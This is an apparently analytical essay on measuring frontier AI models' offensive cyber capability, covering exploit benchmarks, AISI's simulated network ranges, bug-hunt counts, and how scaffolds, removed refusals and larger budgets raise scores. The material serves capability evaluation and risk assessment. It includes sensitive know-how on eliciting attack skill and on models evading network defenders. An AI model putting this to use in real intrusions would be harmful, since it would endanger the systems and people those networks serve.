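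Memorized flaws still help an attacker, since many computers run outdated software, but they don't help against a program whose flaws nobody has published. To measure how well a model can attack without relying on memorized flaws, OpenAI built a replacement set from V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The security company MindFort describes a set of 20 serious V8 flaws across 13 Chrome releases. It calls this set ExploitBench, but the public ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so MindFort is probably describing the replacement set.

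OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws, while producing far less text. In the process, it also found and used two vulnerabilities unknown to the maintainers. Remembered exploits therefore don't fully explain the jump over Sol.

One published commentary puts Astra's score on OpenAI's new set at 39.0%. Memorisation may not explain the whole 61-point drop from its old score, because the new flaws may be harder and V8's defences may have improved. The scoring may also differ. If 39% is an average over single attempts and every flaw is equally hard, Astra would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61^5). With only 20 flaws, a score near 40% has a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%.

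A better way to estimate the effect of contamination would be to give both sets to a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the new set, that would suggest the new flaws are harder to exploit. If it did equally well on both, memorization would be the likely reason for Astra's drop. The model would have to be strong enough to exploit some of the flaws, which rules out most older models.

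The protection is also temporary, because the training data of 2027 models will probably include descriptions of the flaws from summer 2026. Evaluators will then have to collect new flaws and test the previous generation on them too, so they can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier set.

Keeping the targets private prevents contamination while they stay private. SRE-Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 privately developed programs, and the model must work out what they do without the source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Contamination cannot explain the difference, but the test was already saturated when OpenAI added it to its system card.

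ExploitGym has remained useful for longer. The commentary that gives the 39% figure also quotes a score of 42.4% for Astra on OpenAI's version of the benchmark. Its developers estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws are exploitable, which would put Astra at between 61% and 71% of the highest attainable score. The benchmark can therefore still measure an improvement, but perhaps not a second jump.

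### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who can exploit a single program still has to reach the machines that matter. In May 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges for testing this, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. The checkpoint of Mythos Preview that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

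In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, which AISI describes as small and undefended. Completing them shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could have broken in from outside or coped with any opposition.

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder in both respects, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on each machine that detects attacks.

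The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section but gave no hints about how. There was no planted route, so even AISI didn't know beforehand whether the range could be solved.

| Model | Attempts completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
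| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that its staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Success rates cannot distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the newer model took only about 36% as long and cost about 39% as much. Time and cost can therefore show an improvement after a test is saturated. They are imperfect measures of skill, because a developer can make a model faster with better hardware or cheaper by cutting the price. For this reason, Lee and Brumley limited turns in ExploitBench instead of hours or dollars.

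### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI's report on the range lists many limitations. The models' safeguards were off. The detection software could react automatically, but no security staff or AI system monitored or responded to alarms. One protection for stored Windows passwords was also off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.

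Unlike most real networks, this one was small, had no real users or forgotten old systems, and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins. The lack of users and old systems may have made it harder to attack, since users make mistakes and old systems often have known flaws. AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

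The most awkward limitation was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly from their starting point. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there. Zero Energy was supposed to test both the break-in and what follows it, but the results are weak evidence about the break-in.

The fault distorts the comparison between generations less, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a network with the same fault and failed every time. If Sol reached the internal systems and got stuck there, the difference lies in the later stages of the attack. If it never noticed the fault, the difference may lie partly in spotting such faults, which is also useful to an attacker. The number of successes can't distinguish these cases, but a record of how far Sol got in each attempt could.

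### A skill the jump left behind

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is better suited to measuring GPT-6 Astra's gain, because neither Astra nor its predecessor scored near 0% or 100%. It has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an attack, adapt it and recover from failures. Irregular reported average scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra, a gain of about 1.4 in log-odds.

Astra improved on Sol both by solving more scenarios and by solving them more reliably. Sol solved six of the ten at least once, and Astra solved nine. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded on about 45% of its attempts at the scenarios it solved at least once, and Astra on about 66%. Claude Mythos 5, another earlier model, had scored higher than Sol, at 36.7%. Astra's gain over Mythos 5 is smaller, at 0.9 in log-odds, provided that Irregular tested both models in the same way.

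Irregular's Atomic Challenges, which test single skills, show where Astra improved and where it did not:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores in this comparison are 4 to 6 points lower than in the results quoted in the section on CTFs, which shows how much these averages can vary for the same model. With either set of results, Astra was about as good at evasion as Sol.

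Both models failed almost half of their evasion attempts, so their scores had room to improve. The tasks were also solvable, since Sol had solved every one at least once. But there are only 22 Atomic Challenges across all three skills, so a moderate improvement in evasion could have gone unnoticed.

If evasion did not improve, the results from Zero Energy should be read more cautiously. GPT-6 Astra typically spent more than 42 hours on that network, with nobody watching for intruders. On a network with an alert security team, it would have had to stay hidden for much of that time or finish much sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed might help it there even if it is no better at hiding. AISI wrote in May that it was adding active defences to its tests. Testing both models on a range with defenders who respond would show how much of the jump remains.

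## Do bug hunts in real software show a jump?

A bug hunt avoids several weaknesses of puzzles and simulated networks. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the model has to decide where to look. The model cannot have read in training about a flaw that nobody has found yet. The score also has no fixed ceiling, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains.

The lack of an answer key is also the main difficulty, because most bug hunts produce only a count of flaws, and that count depends on many things besides the model.

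### How spending can look like skill

Suppose a program contains N flaws, and each pass over the code has the same independent probability q of finding any one of them. After n passes, the expected number of different flaws is

found = N × (1 − (1 − q)^n).

If a single pass has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, ten passes find about 9.6% of the flaws and a hundred passes find about 63%. An organisation that went from ten passes to a hundred would therefore report about 6.6 times as many flaws with the same model.

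Earlier searches have the opposite effect. Each repair lowers N, and the remaining flaws tend to be harder to find, so q falls too. A better model may well find fewer flaws than its predecessor if it searches the same program second.

### The Glasswing spike

Both effects matter for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began in April 2026 with about fifty partners and up to $100 million in model credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

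Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records of vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. But the credits arrived at the same time as the model. In the example where q is 1%, an organisation that went from 10 passes to 42 would find 3.6 times as many flaws with the same model. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

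The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because public records show when someone published a flaw, not when a model found it. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing, or until about 45 days after a patch if that is sooner. Some of the flaws published in April may therefore have been found before the programme began, while many of Mythos Preview's own discoveries would not have appeared until summer. Later counts would also reflect a larger programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, which would raise the total even if the model stayed the same.

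The partners' reports are favourable but seldom compare models. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models. The partners received free credits, so they are not neutral.

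### Firefox's record month

Mozilla's work on Firefox comes closest to a comparison between model generations. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

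The 423 fixes in April were nearly twenty times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5, but the rise had already begun. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, shows 61 and 76 fixes in the two months before. Excluding the 271 attributed to Mythos Preview, April still had 152 fixes, about seven times the 2025 average, so Mythos Preview was probably not the only thing that had changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits "Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models".

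Mozilla had also built a scaffold for the work. TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* reports that the model received files already shown to contain problems and wrote test cases, which Mozilla's existing testing tools then ran. The Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that the resulting reports contained "almost no false positives". That result is impressive, but it is partly due to the tools that chose the files and checked the answers.

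Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox first, which left Mythos Preview with fewer easy flaws to find. Any increase in scanning or improvement in the scaffold would have helped Mythos Preview find more. A tenfold difference is large enough that the change of model probably explains part of it. Measuring how much would require running Opus 4.6 on the same version of Firefox with the same scaffold and budget.

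### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic has also used its models to search more than a thousand open-source projects for bugs. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
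| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The largest number in the November column is about sixty times the smallest. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. The number of patches depends heavily on how fast maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

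The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but this doesn't mean 94% of the candidates are new vulnerabilities. Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most severe, so the firms did not review a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated each other. After it stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, three of November's totals were lower than October's, even though its models had not become worse.

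Severity labels can distort the comparison further. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% real but only 62.4% high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap about five months into the programme. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Comparing new flaws rated by Claude with older ones rated by maintainers would therefore exaggerate the increase by a factor of about 1.8.

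Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. He doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings, partly because its ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. The objection based on the ledger is weaker, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details creates a new entry.

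The dashboard combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so even a count without errors would not show a jump.

### One flaw in curl

The best-known disappointing result comes from curl. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan the project's 178,000 lines of code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one and rated it low severity. Of the four it rejected, three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The scan also reported about twenty lesser bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

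Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than these tools, and concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing". He added that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

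In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that "countless people" explained the result by calling curl some of the most scrutinised code in existence. Epoch AI similarly inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything that Mythos Preview otherwise would have.

Judging by later releases, the scan probably missed dozens of flaws. At the time of the scan, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and his earlier release notes, the total had since reached 215, and a release planned for 14 October would fix 22 more, including one of high severity. That makes 49 in about five months, including the one from the scan, though some may be in code written after May.

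The curl result is therefore weak evidence that earlier tools had left nothing to find. It is also weak evidence against the model, because the single scan, whose budget is unpublished, may have been too brief. If one pass had a 5% chance of finding each of 49 flaws, it would find at most one about 29% of the time, while a hundred passes would find nearly all of them.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

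AISLE, a start-up that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with AI, had helped curl earlier. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with finding six of 18 curl vulnerabilities disclosed around June. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, though he has a commercial interest in this view because AISLE sells such a system.

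In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, one model worked out the whole problem and another came close, but a third declared the code secure.

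These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview because Fort had already selected the function containing the flaw, explained how it fitted into the system, and in some cases hinted at what to consider. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

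A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on both versions of the code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

False alarms matter much more when a model has to search a whole codebase. Suppose the codebase contains 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed. A model that recognised every flaw but raised false alarms on two thirds of the sound functions would produce ten correct reports and about 6,660 wrong ones. The repaired function was an unusually hard case, because it looked almost the same as the flawed one, but even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 wrong reports. A model that found only six of the ten flaws but raised false alarms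 on just one sound function in a thousand would be far more useful, because a person would have to check only about sixteen reports.

Fort acknowledges that his tests did not involve searching a whole codebase. He replies that a good system narrows the search before the model reads the code and filters out false alarms afterwards, and that Anthropic's scaffold does something similar. This is a fair point about how people use these models, but his experiment did not test the system that would do the hardest part of the work.

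AISLE's record is better evidence. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between September 2025 and April 2026. The April advisory credits AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. After Anthropic searched FreeBSD, AISLE found three more flaws in it.

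Systems built on widely available models were thus finding serious flaws in well-tested software before Mythos Preview came out. A new model's impressive discoveries do not, on their own, show that older models could not have made them. But the OpenSSL credits do not show how much either company spent on the search, or what AISLE's system would find if it used Mythos Preview. The security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Neither he nor most of those who claim the opposite offer a side-by-side test.

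### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test would have the old and new models search for bugs in the same software version. The evaluators would choose a version that neither model could have read about in training, and block internet access so that neither could look up later fixes. Both models would get the same scaffold, tools, number of attempts and budget. If the new model costs more per token, the evaluators would ideally compare the models at equal tokens and again at equal cost.

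People who don't know which model wrote each report would then check all the findings, merge duplicates and rate severity on a single scale. Models have recognisable writing styles, so the evaluators should first convert the reports to a standard format to keep the checking blind.

The overlap between the two lists can partly make up for the missing answer key. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the old model finds A flaws, the new one finds B, and both find C of the same ones, then

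estimated total = A × B ÷ C.

Suppose the old model finds 40 flaws and the new one 60, with 30 in common. The old model found half of the new model's flaws, so we estimate that it found half of all flaws and that there are 80 in total. The new model found three quarters of those 80, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. This method assumes that each model's chance of finding a flaw is independent of whether the other finds it. In practice, both will tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

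In this example, 30 flaws appear only on the new model's list and 10 only on the old one's. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 450 trials. The evidence would be weaker if many of the flaws came from the same mistake in the code.

Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for Mythos Preview that tests finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest thing it found was a private Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source programs automatically. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 0.7 in log-odds, which is noticeable but much smaller than its 2.5 lead over Opus 4.6 at building exploits in ExploitGym. Some of the difference may come from the stronger baseline, since Opus 4.8 is newer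 than Opus 4.6.

### GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber

In a better-controlled test, Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, its suite of bug hunts. Evaluators can verify whether a model has reached each challenge's goal, so the result doesn't depend on severity labels or on how they count duplicates. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a gain of about 1.2 in log-odds, which is far more than chance could explain.

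| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

Irregular had grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Astra did much better on Easy than on the rest, but better on Hard than on Medium. People's expectations of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how well these models perform. The results therefore do not show Astra advancing from one level to the next, and the labels are of little use for predicting which challenges its successor will solve.

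Elite has only seven challenges. If Sol had the same 17% chance of solving each one as it had on Hard, it would still fail all seven about 27% of the time. With Astra's 39% chance, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the Elite challenges are probably harder for Astra than the Hard ones. Irregular writes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

FrontierCyber doesn't fully separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. The model has to reach the goal, and some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability. Some of Astra's gain could therefore come from the better exploit-building already seen in other tests. But Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. In another case, the flaw was in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off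 the browser's sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

Unequal spending probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol at the same price per token.

### Two narrower tests

SEC-bench Pro comes closer to isolating the ability to find flaws. It uses 183 known vulnerabilities in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model must find a flaw and supply an input that demonstrates it, but need not build a full exploit. Because the flaws are already known, evaluators can check the model's findings against them, but the model may also have seen them in training.

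The public grader runs the model's input on the vulnerable software, on a copy with the target flaw repaired, and on the latest version, then tries to determine whether the target code caused the failure. OpenAI found this last step unreliable. Because the grader's mistakes capped scores, OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the target code stops the input from working.

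This makes the test's history hard to interpret. In June, before the repair, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI reported 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. An unknown part of the 16-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol may come from the better grader.

Sol's and Astra's scores differ by only about 12 flaws out of 183, or 0.4 in log-odds. With one attempt per flaw, this difference could be due to chance. SEC-bench Pro therefore gives little sign of a jump in finding vulnerabilities, although contamination may have raised both scores and hidden part of the gain.

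OpenAI's own Sandbox Bench suggests the opposite. It has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. The model receives the source code and, as in FrontierCyber, must both find a flaw and exploit it. It succeeds if it retrieves a flag. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 200 trials.

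### A browser and an operating system

In its most demanding bug hunts, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra look for flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well defended. Human researchers usually steer an AI model away from dead ends and towards promising code. Here, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI workers it could direct).

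Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new vulnerabilities and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

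These successes contributed to OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical, but they don't measure a jump, because OpenAI reported no matching run by GPT-5.6 Sol. They also seem to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra never defeated a fully hardened target. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Running Sol on the same two targets, with the same tools, subagents and hours, would show how much of what Astra did was new.

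## How much of a gain comes from the model, and how much from the effort of testing it?

A score depends on both the model's capability and how hard the evaluators worked to draw it out. With fewer hours and no subagents, GPT-6 Astra might have failed to break out of the browser's sandbox, and OpenAI would have recorded a weaker result. If both capability and effort change between generations, the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

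The effort put into testing can make the gain between models look larger or smaller than it is. If evaluators give a new model better tools and a larger budget than its predecessor had, the apparent jump may be an ability that the older model also had but earlier tests didn't elicit. If they give both models a small budget, a real jump may stay hidden, because both run out of tokens before finishing tasks that only the new model could complete with more.

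### What a failure proves

A model that legitimately completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails under one set of conditions may still be able to do the task with better elicitation.

Latent capability is a useful measure only with some limit on effort. With unlimited attempts, even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce a working exploit, and almost any model could become a different and better one with unlimited further training. A more practical measure is what a model could do for someone with a given amount of money, time and skill, which will differ between an amateur with a small budget and an intelligence agency.

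Risk thresholds usually concern latent capability. OpenAI describes a model at its Critical level as one that can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tests measure only demonstrated capability, so someone has to judge how far the tools and access in the test fell short of the right ones.

Evaluators can improve prompts and scaffolds, increase budgets and allow more attempts. They can also remove refusals and fine-tune the model (train it further on a fairly small amount of data).

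### Old models, new tricks

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published techniques and expressed their benefits in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the technique's gain is C′ ÷ C.

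One example in the survey is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the computing power used in Toolformer's original training. Most techniques in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

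Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, not offensive capability. Developers have also built some of the techniques into newer models. In 2023, prompting a model to think step by step improved its results on many tests by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Reasoning models now learn to do this in training, so prompting them to do it no longer adds the same gain. If a new model has such a technique built in, its lead over its predecessor will be large in a bare scaffold, but smaller if the evaluators let the predecessor use the technique too.

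More effort in testing has also raised scores on offensive cyber tasks. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, recall that Meta's researchers reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory flaw, which Google's Project Zero team raised to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. Staff at Palisade Research, the AI safety group where Petrov and Volkov work, spent five weeks on the InterCode-CTF puzzles and reached 92% with GPT-4o and a simple agent, compared with an earlier 40%.

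The InterCode-CTF comparison may not isolate the effect of testing effort. Petrov and Volkov attribute the 40% score to GPT-4o as well, but they cite a 2023 paper for it, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An older model probably produced the lower score, so some of the 52-point rise may be due to the newer model.

In March 2025, Palisade invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two CTF competitions, with $7,500 in prizes. It used its own agent's performance to choose 20 puzzles for the first competition, expecting AI to solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the six other agents each solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17, but both missed only one puzzle, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between them.

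The second competition had 62 puzzles. The agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20. Palisade's agent based on Claude Code, which had also solved 19 puzzles in the first competition, solved 5. Its scaffold was not designed to connect to other machines, which about two thirds of the puzzles required, so it could hardly have solved more than about 21 however good its model was. The agents may have differed in their models as well as their scaffolds, so these results don't measure exactly how much of the gap came from the scaffold. But they do show that a scaffold that works very well on one test can severely limit an agent on another.

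### Coaching helps some models and hurts others

Lee and Brumley measured the effect of prompting more carefully, using an ExploitBench variant with added prompts. These urge a model to continue, to submit its work if it has not done so for fifty turns, and to focus on its most promising approach once it has used three quarters of its turns. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox.

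| Model | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching, but with coaching GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly three times as many flaws. Part of Gemini's drop may be technical, since connection failures became about three times as common and ended some runs early. Even so, an evaluator who had tested the models only with coaching, or only without it, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the two compare in general.

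In Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws but ran its own code on only one. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the best result from any model other than Mythos Preview was two of 41 flaws, again only with a proprietary scaffold. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 without a proprietary scaffold. A better scaffold therefore closed very little of the gap in code execution.

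Codex had a much larger effect on cost. An attempt with Codex cost about $10 on average, compared with $51 in the standard scaffold, so the same budget covered about five attempts instead of one.

### Budgets that grow with the model

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test much, because models lost track of their work or repeated their mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

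Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5 points takes about as many additional tokens as the entire budget up to that point.

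AISI compared generations on The Last Ones by plotting the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. At 100 million tokens, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 had completed 16, and both curves were still rising. Recent models also gained disproportionately from larger budgets in AISI's May tests. The comparison with the oldest models is weaker, because AISI stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens and gave several others only five full-length runs.

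*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats such a curve as flat when the score is growing by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all ten models tested on AISI's CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two were Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had little left to complete.

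A small token budget limits performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent used to solve a task scaled with the time a human expert would need, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task that takes an expert an hour takes an agent millions of tokens. If tokens were the only obstacle, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million would let a model complete tasks at least 20 times as long. In AISI's tests, the time horizon of the best models rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14, so other obstacles evidently remained.

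Even a sevenfold rise is large compared with the gains between generations. It is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February. The Decoder reports a similar effect in the Lyptus Research study, where GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens. At that study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the larger budget had the same effect as 10 months of progress. By comparison, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of its trend. An analyst who compared an old model's score at a small budget with a new model's score at a large one could therefore report a false jump bigger than the real one.

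More tokens don't help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, every model's score on a test of medical conversations levelled off within the usual token budget, and nearly doubling the budget on one set of programming tasks added 0.3 points. AISI thinks agents gain most where they can check their own work, which is usually possible when building an exploit.

A flat curve also doesn't prove that evaluators have reached a model's limit, because the scaffold may simply handle long runs badly. Lee and Brumley point out that failed runs on ExploitBench often stopped with turns to spare, and conclude that most models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than the budget. The evidence supports them for full control of V8. But on the easier goal of control inside the sandbox, GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22 under the same 300-turn limit, so some of its failures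 at that level were due to elicitation.

### A one per cent chance, 200 times

Repeated attempts can turn a very unreliable model into a useful one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

In AISI's joint study with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, 200 attempts with two successes cost $2,000, or $1,000 per success. Irregular recommends reporting the cost per success because it shows whether an attack is worth an attacker's money.

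In ten attempts, this model would probably never succeed, and neither would a predecessor with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt. Even over 200 attempts, the predecessor would have only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. A ten-attempt test would therefore probably miss that the newer model is dangerous in the hands of a patient attacker, while its predecessor was nearly useless to one.

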